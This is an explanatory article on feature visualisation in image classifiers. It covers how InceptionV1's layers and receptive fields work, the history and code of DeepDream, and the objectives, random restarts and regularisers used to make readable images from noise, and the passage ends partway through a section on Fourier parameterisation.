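# Feature visualisation from noise in image networks, and what it shows about learned dog and cat features

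## Image networks, their layers, and the origin of DeepDream

Feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, is a way of studying a neural network by making an image that strongly activates one chosen part of it. The usual method starts with random noise and changes the pixels in small steps to increase that part's response. On a network that classifies photographs, the result may be stripes, curves, fur, eyes or a whole animal head, depending on the part. The best-known offshoot is DeepDream, a program that Google engineers released in 2015 and that became famous for filling photographs with eyes and dogs' faces.

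Those dogs do not come from the network's earliest layers. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook with Google's code, amplifies a middle layer by default, and a lower layer produces edges and textures instead. For *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made pictures for every detector in nine successive layers of the same network. The paper's appendix describes local textures in the first two of these layers and first mentions dog eyes in the third.

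### From pixels to activations

An image classifier takes a photograph and gives a score for each category on a fixed list. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high enters the classifier as three grids of numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A stack of layers turns these numbers into the final scores, with each layer computing a new set of numbers from those of the layer below.

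Most of the work happens in convolutional layers. Such a layer holds many small grids of weights, or kernels. In the first layer of InceptionV1, the network behind DeepDream, each kernel covers a patch of 7 × 7 pixels in all three colours, which makes 147 weights. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then replaces any negative total with zero, a step that goes by the name of ReLU. The kernel moves two pixels along and the calculation starts again, until the kernel has covered the whole picture. In symbols, the output at position (x, y) is

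a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j, c) · p(2x + i, 2y + j, c))

where b is the bias, w the weights and p the pixel values. The sum runs over the 49 places (i, j) in the patch and the three colours c.

The output is high where the patch resembles the kernel. For example, a kernel with positive weights in its left half and matching negative weights in its right half gives a high output wherever a bright area has a dark one directly to its right. On a blank wall, the positive and negative products cancel, so the output is close to zero.

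Sliding one kernel over the picture produces one grid of outputs, called a channel. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 kernels and so 64 channels, each with 112 × 112 positions because the kernel moves two pixels at a time. A unit is one such channel, and it detects a single pattern. Its activation is the number it outputs, and a higher number means a stronger response. Because the kernel uses the same weights at every position, a unit that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of the image responds to the same edge anywhere else.

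The literature usually calls these detectors "neurons", but the meaning varies. *Feature Visualization* uses "neuron" for a channel at a single position and lists the whole channel as a separate target for maximisation. Elsewhere, the word often means the whole channel. The distinction affects the resulting image, because maximising a low-layer channel at every position tiles the image with copies of its pattern.

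The next convolutional layer does the same arithmetic on the 64 channels below it instead of on three colours. Its kernels can therefore combine edges, and a unit two or three layers up can respond to a curve by adding short edges at slightly different angles. Pooling layers, which have no weights, sit between some of the convolutional layers. In InceptionV1 they keep only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and move two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the grid. An activation after pooling is less tied to an exact location and reflects a larger area of the image.

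### How training sets the weights

The kernels are learned from a large collection of labelled photographs rather than designed by hand. The network's weights start out random. The network computes its scores for a photograph, and a formula turns the gap between those scores and the correct label into a single error value. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, then gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. Training adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with the next photographs.

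*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 for that year's ImageNet challenge, which had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. The labels name whole objects, not individual features such as eyes, whiskers or fur, so a unit that responds to fur exists only because fur helped to tell the categories apart.

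The features that help a network assign labels need not be the ones a person would pick. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) ran a network in reverse to produce its picture of a dumbbell, and the dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network had perhaps never received a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

Training a network uses calculus to adjust its weights while leaving the photographs unchanged. Feature visualisation uses the same calculus to adjust the image instead of the weights.

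### The layers of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, set a new state of the art in the 2014 challenge. It is small and old by 2026 standards, but most unit-by-unit studies of image classifiers examine it, so it is the main example here.

Its layers, from the input upwards, are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c, mixed4d, mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b, followed by the final step that produces the category scores. Pooling layers follow conv2d0, conv2d2, mixed3b and mixed4e. Other software uses different names for these layers. The layer that DeepDream amplifies by default is called inception_4c in Google's notebook, 4c in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, and mixed4c in most later work.

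The network's distinctive "mixed" layers each send their input through four parallel branches. Three branches apply kernels of size 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 respectively, and the fourth pools the input before applying 1 × 1 kernels. The layer stacks the resulting channels into a single output, so two units in the same layer may draw on patches of quite different sizes.

The first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, are called the early layers and hold 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 units, or 1,056 in all. The middle layers are mixed4a to mixed4e, where detectors for animal parts and heads become common. This boundary is a convention and slightly inexact, since mixed3b already contains a few crude detectors for very small heads.

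### The receptive field

A unit at one position can respond only to the part of the image that reaches it through the layers below. That patch is its receptive field. It grows from layer to layer by a simple rule:

r_new = r_old + (kernel − 1) × spacing

Here r is the width of the patch in pixels, kernel is the width of the layer's kernel, and spacing is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions in the grid that the kernel slides over. A kernel of width 3 covers three neighbouring positions, so it widens the patch by twice the spacing. The spacing starts at 1 and doubles after each layer whose kernel moves in steps of two. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive an equivalent formula and extend it to branched networks. Where the branches line up, as they do in InceptionV1, the widest path determines the patch's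 width. In a mixed layer, that path runs through the 5 × 5 kernels.

| Layer | Widest kernel | Spacing (pixels) | Largest receptive field (pixels) | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | 1 | 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 | 64 |
| pooling | 3 | 2 | 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 | |
| conv2d1 | 1 | 4 | 11 + 0 × 4 = 11 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3 | 4 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 | 192 |
| pooling | 3 | 4 | 19 + 2 × 4 = 27 | |
| mixed3a | 5 | 8 | 27 + 4 × 8 = 59 | 256 |
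| mixed3b | 5 | 8 | 59 + 4 × 8 = 91 | 480 |
| pooling | 3 | 8 | 91 + 2 × 8 = 107 | |
| mixed4a | 5 | 16 | 107 + 4 × 16 = 171 | 512 |

The input image is 224 pixels wide. A unit in conv2d2 draws on less than a tenth of that width, and a unit in mixed3b on about two fifths at most. The patch nearly doubles in width from mixed3b to mixed4a, because a pooling layer between them makes the 5 × 5 kernels work on a coarser grid. In the next layer, mixed4b, the calculated width is 235 pixels, which is wider than the whole image.

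This explains much of why units that respond to heads appear only in later layers. A dog's head that fills half the width of the photograph is 112 pixels across, which is too wide for any unit in the early layers to cover, but not for some in mixed4a. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the head of a dog at the far end of a lawn might be 40 pixels across and would fit inside a mixed3a patch. A unit also needs enough layers beneath it to combine edges into eyes and a nose, and then combine those into a face. Araujo and colleagues make a similar point about whole networks. They conjecture that recognising objects requires a large receptive field, but say that a large field is not enough.

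The computed sizes are also upper limits. Units in the 1 × 1 branch of mixed4a cover 107 pixels, not 171. And the pixels within a patch do not count equally, since those near the centre reach the unit by more paths than those at the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of the pixels falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the area with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A mixed3b unit with a nominal 91 pixels probably depends mostly on a good deal less. (Readers who go back to the InceptionV1 paper should know that Szegedy and colleagues use "receptive field" for the full 224 × 224 input, which is a different thing.)

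### From activation maximisation to DeepDream

The idea of running a network in reverse is older than the networks that made it famous. J. P. Lewis published a related method, with gradient descent as a tool for creating patterns, in 1988. The version that later work builds on comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who also gave activation maximisation its name. At the time, researchers could display the weights of a first layer directly as little pictures, but they had no comparably simple way to show what a unit higher up responds to. Erhan and colleagues proposed to search for the input x* that solves

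x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h is the unit's activation, θ stands for the trained weights, which do not change, and ρ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without that last condition an image could score higher just by having larger numbers in it.

Their experiments were tiny by later standards. The networks had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and from 12 × 12 patches of natural images. Each search began with random pixels and followed the gradient until the activation stopped rising by much. They repeated it from nine random starting points, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from. They allowed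 that they might have been lucky, or that the result might hold only for networks trained on this kind of data. Their caution was sensible, since in larger networks several quite different patterns can strongly activate the same unit.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) credited this work in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and applied its approach to convolutional classifiers, a type of network that includes InceptionV1.

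DeepDream began as a side project. According to Miller's *DeepDream*, an article drawn from the book *The Artist in the Machine*, Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer on Google's SafeSearch team in Zurich, woke shortly after midnight on 18 May 2015 and began writing the code. A group at Oxford had been reconstructing photographs from the activations inside a network to find out how much of the original remained. Mordvintsev instead amplified whatever a hidden layer had already responded to. He started with a photograph of a cat and a beagle, and used only the cat. After several passes, the cat had turned into a creature with two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches and canine features all over. Those canine features must have come from the network, since the beagle was not in the image he used.

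Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism* on 18 June 2015. They released the code on 1 July with *DeepDream*, in which they invited readers to supply an image and choose which layer to enhance. Google's *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023, but newer tools still use the technique.

### Starting from noise or from a photograph

Both kinds of picture are called DeepDream, but they are different kinds of evidence. When the process starts from a photograph, the result depends on both the photograph and the network. *Inceptionism* describes a feedback loop in which the first pass makes a cloud that looks slightly like a bird look more like one, the network then responds to the bird more strongly, and further passes produce a detailed bird. In its examples, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects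 appeared in leaves. A dog's face in such a picture shows that the layer has features for dogs, but also that something in the photograph activated them.

When the starting image is random noise, anything recognisable in the result comes from the optimisation, which is guided by the trained weights and any constraints the researcher added to keep the image readable. The noise may influence where a pattern forms and which of several possible patterns appears, but it contains no cloud or cat for the process to exaggerate.

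The weights reflect the training photographs. The "dreams" generated from noise at the end of *Inceptionism* came from a network trained on MIT's Places collection, which consists of scenes, and they are full of architecture rather than animals.

Google's notebook includes a loop that enlarges each result slightly and feeds it back in. After enough rounds, the original photograph no longer matters, so starting from a photograph or from noise can lead to similar results. The choice still matters for a single pass, where a photograph is better for seeing what a layer picks up in a particular scene and noise is better for seeing what a single unit responds to.

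## Making an image from noise, step by step

Feature visualisation needs a trained network, a starting image and a loop of a few lines of code. One of the plainest versions is in *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, a notebook by Mordvintsev that the GitHub user izgzhen reposted in 2018. It makes a picture for one channel inside mixed4d, a middle layer of InceptionV1, as follows:

1. Make an image of 224 × 224 pixels in which every colour value is 100 plus a random number between 0 and 1, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To the eye it is plain grey.
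2. Subtract 117, roughly the average value in the training photographs, and run the image forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Compute the objective, which here is the channel's average activation over all positions.
4. Run backpropagation from the objective down to the pixels. This gives the gradient, which holds one number for each colour value: the rate at which the objective would rise if that value rose.
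5. Divide the gradient by its own standard deviation.
6. Multiply the result by the step size, here 1, and add it to the image.
7. Go back to step 2, until the loop has run 20 times.
8. Stretch the contrast of the final image and display it.

In symbols, each round replaces the image x with

x + η · g / (s + ε), where g = ∂f/∂x

Here f is the objective, g the gradient, s the standard deviation of g and η the step size. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

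A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. Without backpropagation, finding the gradient would require changing each value separately and rerunning the network each time. The loop doesn't depend on convolution. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran it on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between them.

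Step 5 divides the gradient because gradients differ greatly in size between layers and between networks, so a step size that suits one layer could be far too large or too small for another. After the division, a step of 1 changes a typical pixel value by about one level out of 255, so 20 steps can move it by about 20 levels at most. The raw result is therefore rather faint, so the notebook stretches the contrast. Because of this stretching, a vivid picture does not indicate a high activation.

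The notebook reads the channel's value before the ReLU step. If a unit's total is negative everywhere on the grey starting image, its output after ReLU is zero, and a small change to any pixel leaves it at zero. The gradient is then zero, so the loop never changes the image.

Twenty steps are enough for a demonstration, but published pictures usually take many more. Lucid, the software library that accompanies *Feature Visualization*, reports its results after 512 steps. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step for each value according to recent gradients. Its images seemed to keep improving slowly with more steps, so the stopping point was a choice. By contrast, *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that visualised the class outputs of the later network Inception-V3, found that progress levelled off within 2,000 steps. Without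 constraints, the loop tends to produce noisy images, so most researchers add penalties or priors to make them readable.

### A single linear unit

For the simplest kind of unit, no loop is necessary, because the answer follows from a line of algebra. Suppose that a unit multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Its output is

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where w is the list of weights, x the list of pixel values and θ the angle between the two lists when each is treated as an arrow. If the size of the image, ‖x‖, must equal a fixed number ρ, only the angle can vary. The output is highest when θ is zero, which means that the image points in the same direction as the weights:

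x* = ρ w / ‖w‖

Suppose a unit has two weights, 3 and 4, and the images have size 10, meaning their squared pixel values sum to 100. The image (6, 8) gives the highest output, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The image (0, 10), which uses only the pixel with the larger weight, gives 40.

A unit in the first layer of InceptionV1 works this way, except that it also adds a bias and applies ReLU, and neither changes which patch activates it most. That 7 × 7 patch is the unit's own kernel, displayed as a picture. Erhan and colleagues pointed this out when they introduced activation maximisation. For the first layer, the method therefore shows nothing that plotting the weights would not.

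The result holds for a unit at one position. Maximising the average of a first-layer channel over the whole image, before ReLU, gives a quite different image. The 7 × 7 patches overlap, so each pixel receives a sum of several weights from the same kernel, and for an edge detector the positive and negative weights largely cancel. Maximising a single position is therefore a better way to see a first-layer kernel.

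### Choosing the objective

The loop can maximise any quantity whose gradient can be computed through the network, and the choice of quantity determines what the picture is evidence of. *Feature Visualization* lists five common objectives. In the table, a_k(i, j) is the activation of unit k at position (i, j), and S_c is the network's score for class c.

| Objective | Formula | Question it answers |
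|---|---|---|
| One position | a_k(i, j) | What pattern activates unit k at this spot? |
| One channel | average of a_k(i, j) over all positions | What pattern activates unit k across the whole image? |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | sum of a_k(i, j)² over all units and positions | What does this layer already respond to in this image? |
| Class score | S_c | What counts as evidence for class c? |
| Class probability | exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_m), summed over all classes m | What makes class c likely compared with the other classes? |

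The channel objective is the usual choice for studying one unit, even though it repeats the pattern across the image. Optimising for a single position should produce just one copy, according to *Native Objectives*, a documentation page for Lucent, a similar library. Lucent uses the central position by default.

Optimising a single position is also better for finding out how precisely a pattern must be placed. Some units respond to stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall, and others only when the bands line up with their weights. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, note that the channel objective hides this difference because it rewards the pattern at every location. They optimised single positions instead, on images exactly as large as the unit's receptive field.

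The objective for a whole class can be either its score or its probability, and the two behave differently. The network converts class scores into probabilities using softmax, the last formula in the table. If there are only three classes, pug, tabby and car, and each has a score of 2, each has a probability of one third. Raising the pug score to 4 raises its probability to 79%. Keeping the pug score at 2 and lowering the other two to 0 also gives 79%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The pug probability can therefore rise even if the image contains no more pug features than before.

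The probability P_c rises with its own class's score at the rate P_c(1 − P_c) and falls with the score of each other class m at the rate P_c P_m. The rates for the other classes add up to P_c(1 − P_c), so the gradient of P_c always puts as much total weight on lowering their scores as on raising the score of the intended class.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used the score S_c for this reason, and reports that using the probability instead gave less clear pictures. *Feature Visualization* also got better images from the scores but is less certain why, suggesting that softmax may just be harder to optimise through. A reformulation with logarithms, which usually makes such problems easier, seemed to work no better. The paper adds that the probability can be a sensible target when a strong model of natural images constrains the result.

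The objective can also add the activations of two channels, which often produces a mixture of their patterns. *SALVE* (2025) ran much the same loop from random noise, but replaced the unit with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a few active features out of many.

An objective sometimes needs an extra term to make the image specific to its target. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity from images and video. Maximising only one brain region's predicted activity tended to produce images that activated many regions, so Bladon and Bent subtracted the average predicted activity of the rest of the cortex from the objective. The same subtraction could help in an image classifier when neighbouring units respond to nearly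 the same things.

### The released DeepDream code

Google's program consists mainly of two short functions, one for a single step and one for the changes of scale. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* gives these settings as their defaults, and an earlier version of the notebook has the same values:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Layer | inception_4c/output (mixed4c) |
| Step size | 1.5 |
| Random shift | up to 32 pixels in each direction |
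| Steps at each scale | 10 |
| Number of scales | 4 |
| Ratio between scales | 1.4 |

The step function first shifts the image horizontally and vertically, each by a random whole number of pixels between −32 and 32. Pixels that leave at one edge come back at the opposite one. The function then runs the image forward to mixed4c and stops there, since the later layers aren't used. The code then sets the gradient at mixed4c equal to the activations, which is the step that defines DeepDream. This gradient is the derivative of half the sum of the squared activations, so each unit's influence on the image is weighted by its activation, and inactive units have no influence.

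Backpropagation carries this gradient down to the pixels. The code divides it by its average absolute value, multiplies it by 1.5 and adds it to the image. Each step therefore changes the pixel values by an average of 1.5 levels, so all 40 steps can change them by an average of at most about 60 of the 255 levels. Finally, the function undoes the shift and clips any values outside the normal range.

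The second function runs these steps at four sizes, which the notebook calls octaves. Its example is a photograph of the sky, 1,024 pixels wide. The code divides the width by 1.4 three times to make smaller copies 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide. It takes ten steps on the smallest copy, then subtracts the original small copy from the result, leaving only the new detail. It enlarges that detail, adds it to the next copy up and takes ten more steps. A pattern 50 pixels wide at the smallest size ends up about 137 pixels wide in the finished picture, with finer patterns on top of it. The network was trained on 224 × 224 photographs, but it can process images of all these sizes because a kernel can slide over a grid of any size.

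The notebook also lets the user steer the result with a second photograph, called the guide. For every position in the working image, the code finds the position in the guide with the best-matching activations and uses those activations as the gradient. In the notebook's example, the guide is a picture of flowers and the activations come from the output of mixed3b. The guide changes the style of the patterns, although the network and its training photographs stay the same.

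Different versions of DeepDream can maximise different quantities. The current TensorFlow tutorial on the program by Mordvintsev and colleagues uses InceptionV3 and maximises the average activation of two layers, without squaring, so every active unit gets equal weight, however active it is. The tutorial takes 100 steps of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each step is roughly 1.3 levels out of 255, close to the original program's step size. The network, layer and objective are worth checking before comparing two DeepDream pictures.

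### Why the strongest pattern takes over

Squaring the activations creates feedback, because whatever the layer responds to already gets the largest boost. A layer without ReLU is simple enough to show this exactly. Let the layer's activations be Wx, where W is a table of weights with one row for each unit. Half the sum of their squares is ½‖Wx‖², and its gradient with respect to the image is WᵀWx. If η is the step size, one step of gradient ascent gives

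x + η WᵀWx = (I + η WᵀW) x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. Every step multiplies the image by the same matrix.

For any such layer, one can split the image into patterns that do not mix, each with its own gain. The gain is the size of the layer's response to one unit of the pattern. A pattern with gain s grows by a factor of 1 + ηs² at each step. Suppose that an image contains equal amounts of two patterns, with gains of 2 and 1, and that η is 0.25:

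| Step | Amount of the pattern with gain 2 | Amount of the pattern with gain 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.05 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.31 | 110 |

The ratio of the stronger pattern to the weaker one grows by a factor of 1.6 at every step, so after ten steps it has grown by a factor of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. Both patterns have grown, but the weaker one is now almost invisible.

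Unequal starting amounts delay this outcome but don't prevent it. If the image starts with a tenth as much of the stronger pattern as of the weaker one, the amounts are equal after about five steps, and after ten there is 11 times as much of the stronger pattern. A photograph may start with a lot of a weak pattern, which can dominate a short run. White noise contains, on average, similar small amounts of every pattern, so the gains determine the result almost from the start.

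If the objective is an unsquared average, this example no longer has feedback, because the gradient is the same at every step, whatever the image contains.

The example illustrates the feedback but proves nothing about real networks. In InceptionV1, ReLU switches units on and off as the image changes, so no single matrix W describes the layer from one step to the next, and two patterns can strengthen or suppress each other. Google's code also rescales each step to the same average size. This effectively shrinks η as the patterns grow, so the stronger one outgrows the other more slowly than in the table. Still, the notebook reports a similar effect. When it repeatedly enlarges its own output and feeds it back in, some patterns turn up more often than others.

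### Random starts and how many runs to make

A run from noise finds one image that produces a high activation, and a different starting image may lead to a different result. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* started from an image of zeros instead and added the average training photograph at the end. This removes the randomness of the starting image, but it produces only one picture per class and doesn't show which other images would also produce a high activation.

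Repeated runs often produce the same kind of pattern in different arrangements. Bladon and Bent made five runs of 3,000 steps for each of seven brain regions. For a region that responds to faces, all the runs produced parts such as eyes, noses and jaw lines, but in different places. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* repeated its runs six times from one noise image with identical settings, and the pictures still varied, although the code had fixed the seeds of its random number generators. One plausible cause is that graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which creates tiny rounding differences that thousands of steps can magnify.

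Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it appears. Cadena and colleagues demonstrated this with a model of a brain cell that responds to stripes of one orientation, wherever the stripes fall. Moving the stripes sideways never reduced the cell's response below 80% of its maximum. But one position produced a slightly stronger response than the rest, and four of six images that began as separate noise ended up there, because gradient ascent moves towards the maximum even when other positions are nearly as good. Anyone looking at those images would wrongly conclude that the cell requires stripes in one exact place.

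A diversity term deals with this by optimising several images of one unit together and rewarding them for being different. The version in *Feature Visualization* first summarises each image by a table called a Gram matrix, with one entry for each pair of units in a layer:

G(k, m) = Σ a_k(i, j) · a_m(i, j), summed over all positions

An entry is large when two units are active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving a pattern to another part of the image hardly changes the table, so the optimiser gains little by doing so. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images. The similarity is 1 for tables with the same proportions and 0 for tables with nothing in common.

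For example, suppose two images each activate only unit 1, with a strength of 1 at ten positions. Their tables are identical even if the positions differ, so their similarity is 1. A third image that activates units 1 and 2 together at ten positions has a similarity of only 0.5 to each of the others. The optimiser would favour a set that includes the third image.

A notebook for Lucid optimises four images at once for unit 9 of mixed5a, subtracting 100 times their total similarity from the unit's activation. In *Feature Visualization*, the pictures of this unit show several types of ball. The same technique showed that a mixed4a unit responds mostly to fur, although its single picture had suggested the top of a dog's head.

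*Feature Visualization* warns that the diversity term, which pushes the images to differ from one another, can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. A new detail in one of four pictures may therefore come from this term. Comparing the unit's activation with and without the detail can help check this.

Cadena and colleagues instead maximised the smallest distance between any two images, measured in the activations of the layer below, because maximising the average distance would let the images gather in two opposite groups. They repeatedly doubled the weight of the diversity term and kept the largest weight that left the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In an early layer of VGG-19, another image classifier, this made the smallest distance between two images at least twice as large as in plain runs from noise, and up to 100 times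 as large for some units. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variation between images, so VGG-19 must have acquired most of its tolerance in training.

A larger image can show some of the variety in a single run. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* used 768 × 768 pixel images and 10,000 steps. Its picture for the class "lemon" contained whole and sliced lemons, some close up and others far away.

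Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, would replace the search for a maximum altogether. They propose drawing many images x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how common such an image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation of the feature and β sets how much the activation counts. Common images with a fairly high activation then appear alongside rare ones with a very high activation. That is closer to what most people want to know about a unit. The method needs an image generator to supply p(x), though, and the generator's own habits can then colour the pictures.

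There is no established number of runs. Erhan and colleagues made nine and kept the strongest result, while Bladon and Bent stopped at five because of the computation required. For one unit, five or six plain runs followed by a batch of four images with a diversity term seem a reasonable minimum. The plain runs show how much the image depends on the starting noise, and the batch shows how far the image can change before the activation drops.

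Publishing all the pictures with their activations is best, because showing only the clearest one makes a unit look more specific than it is. Bladon and Bent show all their runs in a grid, except that they replaced one of the five face pictures with the clearest face their method had ever produced. They disclose this in the caption.

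## Keeping the image readable, and what each constraint adds

An unconstrained picture fills with fine-grained noise, in which neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark or between clashing colours. *Feature Visualization* reports that a long optimisation run also brings out some of what the unit detects, but that the noise dominates. Every remedy adds some information about what images should look like, and the strongest remedies can add information about what dogs look like.

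### Why plain gradient ascent gives noise

Some of the noise comes from backpropagating through layers that skip positions. The seven-pixel kernels in InceptionV1's first layer move two pixels at a time, so columns of pixels alternate between falling under four kernel positions and three. Rows alternate in the same way, so each pixel contributes to 16, 12 or 9 outputs of each unit. A pixel's gradient is a sum over those outputs, so it tends to vary from one pixel to the next even when the image doesn't. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace the checkerboards in computer-generated images to the same kind of uneven overlap.

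*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal example of how a kernel can produce a grid pattern. A 2 × 2 kernel with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves over a 16 × 16 image in steps of two, and the objective is the sum of its outputs. Each pixel meets one weight, so the gradient is 1 at three pixels in every four and −1 at the fourth. Following this gradient adds the same regular grid to any image. Some layers of ResNet-50, a classifier common in later studies, have 1 × 1 kernels that move in steps of two. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the positions below such a kernel receive any gradient from it.

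Max-pooling, which InceptionV1 uses between its layers, has a similar effect because backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value in each window. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that the gradient's fine detail jumped at each max-pooling layer of a ResNet-50. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so this part of the noise doesn't depend on what the network learned. Average pooling, which shares the gradient among all positions in the window, reduced this noise.

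The rest of the noise is related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that make a network give a wrong answer. These changes work because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a class score responds linearly, and moving any colour value one level in the right direction raises it by 0.001. Moving all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by one level then raises the score by about 150, and the image looks almost the same.

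In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise, raised the probability of one class until it passed 90%, and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard classifier of 32 × 32 pictures, which have 3,072 colour values, they found about 3,060 directions, compared with only about ten for real photographs of one category. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they found over 130,000 out of 150,528. Almost any noise image is therefore close to another noise image that the network confidently labels as a dog, and gradient ascent reaches that image long before an ear appears.

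Class scores have another weakness as targets. Adding the same function h(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes each score's gradient by the gradient of h, which can be anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), who showed that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. In principle, the picture for "pug" could therefore change completely while the network's classifications stayed the same.

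### Penalising and blurring fine detail

The mildest remedy subtracts a penalty from the objective, so that the loop maximises

f(x) − λR(x)

where f is the activation, R the penalty and λ its weight. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, 100 has a total variation of 500. A single sharp edge, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, costs only 100, and so does a gradual ramp from 0 to 100. Some versions square the differences, and then the edge costs 10,000 and the ramp 2,000, which favours soft transitions over edges.

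Zhou and colleagues point out that a penalty is a hidden assumption about which images are common. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x)) · exp(−λR(x)), where the second factor takes the place of a model of natural images. Using total variation as the penalty amounts to assuming that images are smooth.

Blurring the image after each step works in much the same way. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Stripes one pixel wide vanish after one step. Stripes that repeat every four pixels lose half their contrast each time, so about a millionth of it is left after 20 steps. Stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep about 82% of theirs over the same 20 steps. The gradient adds new detail at every step, so fine patterns can survive, but only if they grow very fast.

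Neither method contains any information about shapes, so neither can put a dog into the picture. Both can remove evidence of one, though, because fur and whiskers are fine detail too. A strong penalty may turn the picture of a fur detector into smooth blobs. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but preserves strong edges, reduces this problem slightly. Blurring the gradient instead of the image is gentler, since fine detail can still build up where the gradient keeps pushing in the same direction.

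### Random shifts, rotations and scales

Another approach moves the image slightly before every step, so that the loop maximises the average activation over many small transformations. If a checkerboard of single pixels moves one pixel sideways, every light square lands where a dark one was, so a change that strengthens the pattern at one step tends to weaken it at another. But an eye 20 pixels wide still overlaps almost entirely with itself after the same move. Shifting also moves the image relative to the grid of kernel and pooling positions, which evens out the gradient between neighbouring pixels over many steps.

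*Feature Visualization* used the following sequence at each step for most of its pictures:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by up to five degrees in either direction.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

These transformations contain no information about animals either, so a dog's face that still appears when they are used is fair evidence that the network has features for dogs' faces. They favour patterns that still work when shifted or rotated slightly. If a unit needs stripes in one exact place, the shifts favour a compromise between positions, so they are best left out when testing how precisely a pattern must line up.

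### Working with waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, some of which span the whole picture while others repeat every few pixels. The Fourier transform, F, gives the strength and position of each wave, and its inverse, F⁻¹, turns the waves back into pixels. In natural images, the strength of a wave falls roughly in proportion to its frequency. *Feature Visualization* builds this into the search by writing the image as

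x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where z is the list of numbers that the loop adjusts and w is a fixed scale for each wave, larger for coarse waves than for fine ones.

In plain gradient descent, the scale w affects each update twice, because the gradient for z is w times the gradient for the wave, and a step in z changes the wave by w times that step. If w is 1 divided by the frequency and the waves have equal gradients, a wave that repeats 32 times across the image grows 1,024 times more slowly than one that spans it once. With Adam, which rescales each gradient, the ratio is closer to 32.

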